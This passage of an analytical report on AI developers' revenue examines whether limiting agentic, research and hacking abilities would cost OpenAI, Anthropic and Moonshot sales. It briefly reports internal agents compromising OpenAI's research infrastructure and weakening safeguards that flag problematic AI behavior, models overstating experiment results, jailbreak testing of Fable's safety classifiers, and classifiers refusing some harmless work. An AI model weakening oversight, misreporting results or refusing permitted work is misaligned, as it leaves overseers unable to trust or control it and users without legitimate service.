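| June | $0.90 billion | $1.45 billion | $2.35 billion | 38% |
| July | $1.19 billion | $1.63 billion | $2.82 billion | 42% |
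| August | $1.60 billion | $1.70 billion | $3.30 billion | 48% |
| September | $2.11 billion | $1.77 billion | $3.88 billion | 54% |

At the published growth rates, business revenue overtook consumer revenue around the end of August, two or three weeks later than Friar told shareholders. The gap is not surprising, because the growth rates are rounded and Friar may have been using a run rate that counted newly signed contracts.

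Yang's *OpenAI's Enterprise Business Has "Strong Momentum"* reports that Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference that July's overall growth was 20%, which agrees with The Next Web. ITHome's *Friar Says OpenAI's Business Revenue Has Passed Consumer Revenue* (2026), in Chinese, instead gives the 20% as consumer growth, but then consumer revenue would have had to fall in August or September to end the quarter only 20% up.

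Businesses accounted for about $2.45 billion, or roughly three-quarters, of the $3.3 billion increase in OpenAI's quarterly revenue. Friar attributed the growth to coding, cybersecurity products and Dots, OpenAI's platform for business agents. Those products rely on abilities that safety advocates want slowed, so limiting those abilities would have cut OpenAI's growth by more than the products' share of revenue suggests. New models and lower prices also contributed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and nobody has separated their effects.

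Most of OpenAI's business customers are probably small. OpenAI (2026) counted more than two million in August, so third-quarter revenue averaged no more than about $800 a month per customer. Friar expects more growth in 2027 from selling through other cloud companies, which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had largely prevented. If OpenAI books those sales net of the cloud companies' share, its revenue will show only part of that growth.

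### Run rates of $40 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion

OpenAI's reported run rate was $40 billion in mid-August and about $50 billion at the end of September. Third-quarter revenue annualizes to $40 billion, which is compatible with both figures because sales rose quickly during the quarter. In the hypothetical monthly path, August annualizes to $39.6 billion and September to $46.6 billion, and the last weeks of September are higher still.

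The Next Web describes the August figure as roughly double that of a year earlier, but Bloomberg compared it with the end of 2025, according to Darth Sahara's Russian-language article *OpenAI Has Doubled Its Revenue Pace in 2026* (2026). Bloomberg's version is more plausible because Ifeng's Chinese-language article *OpenAI's Third-Quarter Revenue Reaches $10 Billion for the First Time* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at 2.6 times that of the year before. The run rate in August 2025 was therefore probably nearer $15 billion than $20 billion.

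Blake reports that OpenAI's run rate was near $70 billion in September, but that figure was more likely a goal for the end of December. Blake says a later revision brought it down to $50 billion, partly because of how the company counts partner sales. That would mean partner sales had inflated the figure by as much as $20 billion a year, which seems unlikely when the whole business side was running at about $25 billion.

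The latest figures support that reading. Ifeng's *OpenAI Prepares for Its IPO* (2026, in Chinese), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below OpenAI's internal target. Steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would have brought the run rate to about $63 billion by then, and $50 billion is 21% below that.

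OpenAI's sales therefore barely grew in October and November, after growing by half in a single quarter. The Chinese-language article *OpenAI Drops User Metric Ahead of IPO* (CFi, 2026) says the company expects revenue of about $35 billion for 2026. The first three quarters brought in about $22.4 billion, and a fourth at a $50 billion annual pace would add $12.5 billion, so the forecast implies almost no further growth this year. The article also gives expected revenue of $105 billion for 2027 and says OpenAI may use as much as $45 billion of cash in 2026.

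OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. In a memo on December 3, its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to consider how a project would affect revenue before starting it. The company's main measure used to be weekly users. It is now "time-discounted revenue", which counts expected future sales at their present value (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*). The memo also said that most projects should aim for results within about six months, according to Ifeng.

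A six-month horizon makes restraint harder to justify inside the company. Delaying a product reduces revenue immediately, while the accident the delay might prevent could be years away. Brockman also expects revenue to depend most on frontier general reasoning models for the next two years. If he is right, delaying a whole generation of models would be the costlier kind of restraint for OpenAI too.

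### Codex's part in the growth

OpenAI's leaders have repeatedly credited its coding agent, Codex, with part of the growth. In July, Friar and board chair Bret Taylor named it alongside the GPT-5.6 models and ChatGPT Work, according to Quartz (2026). Taylor acknowledged that OpenAI had been trying to catch up with Anthropic.

OpenAI has given user numbers for Codex but apparently no revenue figures. The 5 million people who used it each week in July were about 0.5% of the company's weekly users. Their share of revenue was almost certainly larger, since coding agents use so many tokens, but how much larger depends on what they paid on average. The table compares the revenue implied by several possible averages with OpenAI's $40 billion run rate in August.

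| Average revenue per Codex user per month | Codex's run rate | Share of OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.6 billion | 1.5% |
| $50 | $3 billion | 7.5% |
| $100 | $6 billion | 15% |
| $200 | $12 billion | 30% |

The first row could be right if most users had free or cheap plans that they also used for chat. If most users were at work, the last row would mean that Codex brought in more than half of OpenAI's business revenue, leaving little for ordinary seats and API sales. A share between 2% and 15% seems more likely for that date. Codex's share has probably risen since, because business revenue grew so quickly in August and September. As with Anthropic's figures, neither the business share of revenue nor Codex's own revenue would show how much OpenAI earns from coding overall.

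Falling costs complicate any forecast. Friar told shareholders in August that OpenAI's newest model was 54% more efficient at agentic coding. If that means 54% fewer tokens per task, a customer paying by the token would have to run more than twice as many tasks for OpenAI's revenue to stay level, even before any price cut. Friar also said business customers had moved from "tokenmaxxing", or letting staff run up open-ended bills, to comparing the cost of a given amount of useful work. Such customers might accept a limit on agents that wasted a lot of tokens, but they would quickly notice if a rival's agent did the same job for less.

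### What a ChatGPT subscriber is worth

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. The table compares figures from around the start of 2026 with those from the third quarter. The earlier consumer revenue figure is 60% of the roughly $2 billion a month OpenAI was earning at the end of 2025.

| | Around the start of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 900 million | 1.2 billion |
| Subscribers | 50 million | 100 million |
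| Subscribers as a share of weekly users | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Consumer revenue per month | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Subscription revenue per subscriber per month | $24 | $16 |

The last figure leaves out about $85 million a month from advertising. Both per-subscriber figures are approximate. OpenAI passed 100 million subscribers by the end of the third quarter, so it averaged fewer during the quarter and each subscriber paid somewhat more than $16. TechSpot was still reporting the 50 million figure in June.

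The number of subscribers doubled while consumer revenue rose by about 40%, so new subscribers must pay much less on average than earlier ones. Cheaper plans such as Go probably explain much of the difference. In August 2025, 85% of ChatGPT's users lived outside the United States, many of them in countries such as India and Indonesia, where $20 a month is a lot of money.

A flat fee can also lose money on a heavy user. TechSpot has reported that a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000 if the subscriber used it to the full. If one subscriber in a hundred did that, the cost would average $140 per subscriber, or 70% of the fee. The cost would be lower if the $14,000 reflects API prices, which include a profit. Few people could use that much by typing questions, so the expensive subscribers are mostly those who run agents for hours. As with Claude's Max plans, limiting those agents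 would save OpenAI money on any of these subscribers who kept paying.

### Free users and advertising

The reported accounts do not list the cost of free users separately. If OpenAI had spent its entire $7.5 billion cost of revenue in 2025 on the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week that August, each would have cost 89 cents a month. Subscribers and API customers accounted for much of that spending, so a free user probably cost a good deal less.

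If serving each free user costs 30 cents a month, the 1.1 billion people who don't subscribe would cost OpenAI $330 million a month, about a fifth of its consumer revenue. One additional subscriber at $16 a month would cover the cost of 53 free users, so OpenAI has good reason to keep serving them even if only one in fifty eventually subscribes. It can also show them advertisements.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026, and by August its advertising revenue was approaching an annualized run rate of $1 billion. The rate was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (November 30), according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate probably overstates what OpenAI will earn from advertising over the next twelve months, because it was measured at the busiest time of the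 shopping year.

At $1 billion a year, advertising brings in about 8 cents a month for each free user. At $3 billion it brings in 23 cents, which would cover most of the assumed 30-cent cost. The $3 billion is still only 6% of OpenAI's total run rate.

Advertising revenue depends little on the capabilities in dispute. OpenAI can show an advertisement for boots to someone who asks which hiking boots to buy, whether or not its agents can work overnight. Agents that shop for people might eventually bring in more revenue, but advertisers can already pay to appear in ordinary conversations.

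### What people ask ChatGPT

The best public evidence on consumer use comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI. An automated system sorted about 1.1 million sampled conversations by topic, without any researcher reading them. The sample covered the free, Plus and Pro plans through mid-2025 and left out business accounts.

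Practical guidance, such as tutoring, health advice and meal ideas, made up about 29% of ChatGPT messages. Writing and looking for information each made up about 24%, and computer programming only 4.2%. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. At work, people used ChatGPT most often for writing. About two-thirds of all writing requests were to edit, translate or comment on text the user supplied.

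On Claude.ai, by comparison, coding accounted for 36% of use in September 2025. Programmers make up a far larger share of Anthropic's individual customers than of OpenAI's. The two companies also sorted conversations differently, but that can't explain such a large gap.

The 4.2% understates programming's share of ChatGPT's consumer revenue, because free users send many of the messages and programmers are probably more likely than others to subscribe. But even if subscribers sent every programming message, programming would make up only 17% of their messages, assuming they sent a quarter of the total. Some subscribers also paid partly for Codex, which the study did not measure. Technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5% over the year, perhaps because programmers were moving to coding agents and editors.

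The study is also more than a year old and predates ChatGPT Work. OpenAI published a report on ChatGPT use in August 2026, but it covers businesses rather than consumers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, complains that the report omits whether companies earn a return on their spending. Consumers' habits have probably changed since mid-2025, though agents would have had to spread very quickly to replace advice, search and writing as the main uses.

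### Whether subscriptions depend on better agents

Most subscribers seem to pay to use a good general model more than the free plan allows. A student who wants help with chemistry every evening needs a model that explains well and doesn't stop after a few questions. A model that could also spend eight hours rewriting a database would be no more useful to the student, who would have no obvious reason to cancel if OpenAI stopped extending how long its agents can work unattended.

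Subscribers on the most expensive plans differ from other subscribers. In this invented mix of 100 subscribers, the average payment is $16 a month, the same as the actual average in the third quarter.

| Monthly plan | Subscribers | Revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2 | $400 | 25% |
| $20 | 40 | $800 | 50% |
| $7 | 58 | $406 | 25% |

Two people in a hundred bring in a quarter of the revenue, and they are the most likely to run agents for hours. If one of them moved to the $20 plan because OpenAI's agents had fallen behind, revenue would drop by 11%. If both cancelled, it would drop by 25%, although OpenAI would also save the large cost of serving them. Losing two people on the $7 plan would reduce revenue far less.

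OpenAI has not published the number of subscribers on each plan, and the $200 plan's share of subscription revenue depends heavily on that number. If one subscriber in 200 were on the $200 plan, it would bring in only about 6% of subscription revenue.

A broader slowdown would be riskier. The reasoning that helps an agent repair software also helps ChatGPT answer a hard question about tax or a medical test, and a subscriber can easily compare its answer with one from Google's Gemini. Subscribers pay monthly and can leave at the end of any month. If OpenAI trained weaker general models while its rivals did not, it could lose subscribers who had never used an agent.

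OpenAI has already given up a consumer product to concentrate on work that pays better. It shut down Sora, its video generator, earlier in 2026, around the time its leaders signaled a tighter focus on developers and businesses. They apparently judged that coding and business tools were a better use of the company's computing power than video. Holding back agents would instead move OpenAI away from the customers who supplied three-quarters of its growth in the third quarter.

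## Coding agents inside the laboratories: the overlap with AI research

The coding agents that businesses buy also write much of the software that AI developers use to build their next models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing code by hand, to copying snippets from a chatbot, to letting agents write and edit whole files. If the ability that customers pay for is the same one that speeds up AI research, a developer could not hold back automated AI research without also holding back coding, which plausibly earns Anthropic 40% to 70% of its revenue.

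### The steps of a research project

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model learns poorly because its training text contains many near-copies of the same web pages. To test this, the researcher removes the copies, trains one small model on the original text and another on the cleaned text, and compares them. The last column of the table is a rough judgment of what commercial coding agents can do, based on the tests described in the rest of this section.

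| Step | In this example | Does a commercial coding agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Suspecting that near-copies do harm | It can offer ideas, but has done badly when a good one was needed |
| Code | Writing the program that removes the copies | Usually, with failures on difficult systems |
| Running experiments | Starting both training runs and watching for faults | Usually |
| Reading results | Working out whether the difference is real | Partly, with a tendency to overstate |
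| Deciding what to try next | Repeating the test on a larger model, or dropping it | Rarely without a person |

The second and third steps are hard to tell apart from ordinary software work. A bank's programmer might ask the same agent to remove duplicate customer records and then to monitor a long job overnight.

The research group Epoch AI has published a finer breakdown of more than sixty research tasks in six phases, with each task rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. OpenAI used the six phases to sort the tokens that its own researchers' agents produced in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, technical help and the monitoring of training runs had also grown notably, while high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the tokens. Token counts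 probably understate planning, because a decision to cancel a project can take one sentence, while its code may run to thousands of lines.

### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finished researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

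| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

A researcher with 100 three-hour tasks would need 300 hours to do them without agents. If checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes and the researcher has to redo every failure from the beginning, the work would take 264 hours at March's success rate in the first row and 195 at October's. The real saving is probably larger, since a failed attempt often needs only a correction. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July had involved at least one human intervention.

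The figures have two weaknesses. First, OpenAI did not run a fixed test, so researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If they learned to delegate only the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would have risen without any gain in ability, but the rate would understate any gain if they began delegating harder tasks. Second, in the September report, an AI system judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI changed this method for the November comparison.

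Success also varied by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving, which means running finished models for users. Serving code is commercial engineering, so how hard a task is for agents doesn't closely match whether it is research or product work.

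OpenAI's researchers use these agents far more heavily than most customers do. At API list prices, the median researcher's use was worth a little over $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. At the 90th percentile, the October figure was $23,000. Over 21 working days, the October median comes to about $50,000 a month, more than thirty times what Anthropic's top 5% of Enterprise coders spend. OpenAI earns nothing from this use, and list prices overstate what it costs the company. Part of the increase may reflect a switch to more expensive models. Willison (2026) guesses that spending jumped in late July because employees had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, researchers were already using the model that customers got later.

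OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen (2026) quotes the company in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* as saying "humans are still central to AI development".

### Two tests of open-ended research

Most tests of research ability use problems whose answers a computer can check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), describes a test closer to real research. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results.

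The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the same two cases, argues that success on narrow, verifiable tasks has led people to think automated research is closer than it is. Two papers are a very small sample, and graders who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to please. Still, the results are fairly direct evidence that an agent can have the engineering skill a project needs but lack the research judgment.

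Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and spent thousands of dollars on their experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a serious fault in an agent that is supposed to interpret the results of its own experiments.

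Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results provide little evidence about whether they could have invented it. Fable 5 was among the strongest coding models on sale when Anthropic released it in June. Its 2% result shows how badly a commercially valuable coding model can do at finding a new idea, at least on this one problem.

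### Is AI speeding up research?

If coding is the same ability as research, developers with good coding agents should be improving their models faster. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending October 29, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

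METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

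Outsiders cannot check that guess. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, but still considers the central finding significant.

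Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working if METR's assessment is right. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power each used to add one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units and computing power still adds one, algorithms must add three. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, assumes that labor and computing for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms. Under that assumption, tripling algorithmic progress with the same computing takes nine times as much labor (three squared). Cotra's own range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for good ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelve times.

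Other companies' figures suggest a much smaller effect. In OpenAI's November report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, a labor speed-up of about 1.7 times. Answers to a hypothetical survey question are weak evidence, as are staff's informal estimates. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous reading of OpenAI's charts, finds that token use and code per person rose steeply while experiments per researcher almost leveled off. Grendel1209 takes this as a reason to doubt METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's.

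Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company credited the unusually strong score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organizational investment. FutureSearch notes that the model's documentation lists Google's own warning levels for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached". But Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, said in an interview published by The News International on November 29 that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. His statement is hard to reconcile with the October report unless something changed very quickly or the report used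 a stricter test.

Faster coding might not speed up research much, in part because researchers also have other work to do, a point raised in a discussion of estimates by Thomas Kwa of METR. If a project takes ten days, five of them spent on code, making the coding ten times faster cuts the project to five and a half days. Even instant coding would leave the five days of other work. Researchers can get around this by running more experiments and thinking less about each, but only while they have spare computing power.

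### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's statements about its own acceleration changed quickly during 2026. Its safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capability gains at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

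- In August, Anthropic's public risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put its central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.
- On November 2, Anthropic amended its stock-market filing to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had not yet found that any current model crossed it, according to Yang Liang (2026), in the Chinese-language *Anthropic May Soon Reach the Threshold for AI Significantly Accelerating R&D*.
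- On November 5, METR published its assessment. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it judged that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold already, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.
- On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing again. It had now "made a determination that we have met this threshold", as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes it.

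The "imminently" wording was therefore out of date before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The new wording is also narrower than it first appears, because the company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. In documentation dated a day earlier, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, below the threshold but called the judgment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

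It is less clear how central this is to Anthropic's business. Mowshowitz, who expects automated research to arrive soon, describes it as the core of the business plan, but that is his summary and not the filing's wording. The financial evidence is consistent with his description, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models and anything that brings the next one forward is worth a great deal.

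### The case that the abilities are inseparable

On one reading, developers cannot hold back automated research without also holding back coding. *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, argues that AI systems which write and check code have already automated a major component of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues' finding that agents needed no help with the engineering supports this, as does the large share of OpenAI's internal tokens that goes to code. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also tested models that anyone can use, so a good deal of research-relevant ability is already on sale.

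It would be hard to train a model that could repair a payment system but not a training pipeline, because both jobs involve reading unfamiliar code, changing it and interpreting the errors. A developer could instead have the model refuse AI research, but many businesses train small models to spot fraud or predict sales, and their requests would look much like a researcher's. A refusal rule strict enough to stop frontier research would turn away some of these customers, and a looser one would miss a researcher who split the work into innocent-looking pieces.

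The evidence for this reading is strongest for code and experiments. It is weak for research that depends on choosing a good question, because the agents in both open-ended tests fell short at that.

### The case for limiting research while selling coding

On the other reading, a research program needs more than code. Someone has to choose what to investigate, experiments need large amounts of computing, and the developer decides which models its staff may use. The developer could restrict all three without changing what its customers buy.

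OpenAI came close to trying this in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service on which it trained models and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On August 7, OpenAI confined work with Astra to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analyzed.

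OpenAI's sales kept growing throughout, and its third-quarter revenue rose by almost half. A developer can evidently restrict its researchers for a few weeks without an obvious loss of business, but two weeks is too short to show how a longer pause would affect later models.

In the same episode, limiting one model mostly changed which model the researchers trained. They moved most of the freed computing to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%. OpenAI estimates that this offset about 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing, and that the total fell by only around 2%. To slow its research as a whole, a developer would have to cap the total computing it uses for research, perhaps by giving the spare capacity to paying customers.

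Such a cap could have a large effect even if agents kept improving. In Cotra's simplified model, cutting the computing power available for experiments to a quarter halves the rate at which researchers find better algorithms, however good their coding tools are. The effect would be larger if experiments are already the bottleneck, and the nearly constant number of experiments at OpenAI is a hint that they are. It would be smaller if agents learned to get more from each experiment. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

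A proposal on Willison's weblog goes further. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could have access to it. The leader would keep its coding revenue and lose only its own use of the product. Rivals would then be doing research with a better tool than the leader's own staff had, so the lead might not last long. OpenAI's survey, in which researchers valued their agents at 30% of their team's computing, suggests that the leader's research would slow considerably, a loss that current revenue does not reflect.

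Limits on internal use also address a danger that limits on customers would miss. In an October incident report noted by EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. Anthropic told investors that it has no plan for safely letting Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. According to Yang, the company is considering changes to its policy to preserve human control. Such changes would restrict how Anthropic uses Claude in its own research, but customers' programmers would notice no difference.

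On present evidence, removing research ability from models would damage the coding product, but a developer could limit its own research and keep selling coding agents as good as its current ones. Limiting research works best while agents still depend on people to choose the experiments. That dependence may not last, since OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, and newer models have already overtaken those used in the open-ended tests. If the next coding agents can also pick promising experiments, anyone who buys one will have most of what a research team provides, and computing power will be the main thing left to limit.

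## Claude Mythos and Kimi K3.1 Pro: limiting hacking ability while selling coding

Hacking overlaps with coding much as AI research does, but developers have gone further in trying to limit hacking ability while still selling coding. Anthropic restricts who can use its best model's hacking ability. Moonshot, the Chinese developer, tried to build Kimi K3.1 Pro with less of that ability.

Suppose a program crashes whenever a customer enters a very long name, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent reads the code, finds where the program mishandles the name, writes a test that reproduces the crash and repairs the fault. An attacker would need every one of these skills except repair, plus specialized knowledge of how to turn a crash into control of the machine. The agent's developer can try to withhold that knowledge, but withholding the other skills would make the agent worse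 at fixing bugs.

### One model sold under two names

When Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organizations, which used it to find and fix flaws in important software. ITPro names Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco among the partners. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*.

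On June 9, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Fable 5, to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes a second product, Mythos 5, with the same underlying model. Mythos 5 lacks Fable's cybersecurity safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

Separate AI systems called classifiers check each customer request to Fable for possible misuse. If they detect a request related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to copying Claude's abilities into a competing model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the customer sees a notice. Anthropic also planned a version for approved biology researchers that lifts the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones. The company still sells its best model this way. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November, and organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical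 research can apply for Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same per token, so Anthropic still earns money from hacking ability when an approved defender buys it. But it gives up sales to security workers it hasn't approved, who may include many freelancers and small firms.

In early tests, the safeguards stopped Fable from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks when the testers did not try to evade them. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test, and Anthropic concedes that it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely.

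Fable kept nearly all of its coding ability. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its index with the fallback switched on, four points ahead of Opus 4.8.

### What the restrictions cost Anthropic

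The most obvious drawback was that Anthropic waited about two months before selling a model of this class to the public, so customers who wanted one in April or May had to use something weaker. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew much faster in the second quarter, when Fable was on sale for only the last three weeks, than in the third.

An earlier launch might have brought in less than the demand for Fable suggests, because Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Customers were already giving more work to the Opus models that spring. Anthropic included Fable 5 in subscription plans only as a temporary offer, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until more capacity was available. The launch was also disrupted. Techzine reports that Anthropic received a directive from Washington to block access, and the company suspended both models for a time.

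Users also had some requests refused. Fable's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic admitted that it had set them cautiously and that they would catch some harmless work. A company representative told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had chosen to release the model first and improve the safeguards afterward.

An average of 5% can hide a serious problem for a few customers. Imagine 1,000 customers who each run 100 sessions. Fifty are security firms that trigger the classifiers in 80 sessions each, and the other 950 customers trigger them in one session each. The average is just under 5%, but the security firms can hardly use what they are paying for. If such customers gave up on Fable, the average would fall. The 5% also includes biology, where Anthropic at first sent most requests to Opus 4.8, so the hacking safeguards account for only part of it.

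Anthropic's rule on keeping customers' data seems to have caused the most trouble. Anthropic required 30 days of storage for everything that customers sent to models of this class, because an attacker can spread an attack over many requests that look harmless individually. It promised not to train new models on the data. According to Anthropic, the rule changed things only for organizations that had arranged for it to store nothing, but the rule also covered sales through cloud platforms. *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, by TomAnthony, quotes a notice in which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warned that the data of customers who opted in would leave AWS's security boundary.

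A hospital that had promised to keep patient records inside one cloud might therefore have been unable to use Fable even for scheduling. The rule could drive away Anthropic customers whose work had nothing to do with hacking. Microsoft at first held the new technology back from internal use, Techzine reports, though it may have had reasons other than the rule.

Anthropic relaxed its data retention policy in September. Under a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automated monitoring runs in the customer's own cloud, and Anthropic analyzes data only when there is substantial evidence of misuse, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. The Business Index's *Anthropic Reverses Data Policy As Customers Push Back Before IPO* (2026) attributes the change to customers' objections. By late November, business customers could keep prompts and responses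 on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

Anthropic discusses the retention problem in its stock-market filing, and Mowshowitz lists it among the reasons for the weak third quarter. Nobody has estimated its cost in dollars. Anthropic changed the rule within three months, which suggests that the cost was large enough to matter or that the company expected it to be.

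### How Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot could not copy Anthropic's arrangement because it wanted to release K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer has little control over who uses it or for what (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026), so any limit has to be in the model itself.

K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot noticed during development that the model's hacking ability rose steadily with training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises. It removed both from the training of the version it released but kept the general coding tasks. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, which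 is hard to reconcile with the security exercises.

Moonshot then compared the released model with one trained without the cuts. In the test, a model tries to exploit known flaws in real software, with three attempts at each. The first column of scores below comes from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), and the second from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

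| Model | Moonshot's hacking test | Moonshot's test of long coding jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 55.95% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | – |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | – |

Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the hacking score by 57 points. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth of the gain. The released model fails twice as often as the uncut one, but an attacker using it would still succeed with 81 out of 100 flaws of this kind, compared with 90 for the uncut model.

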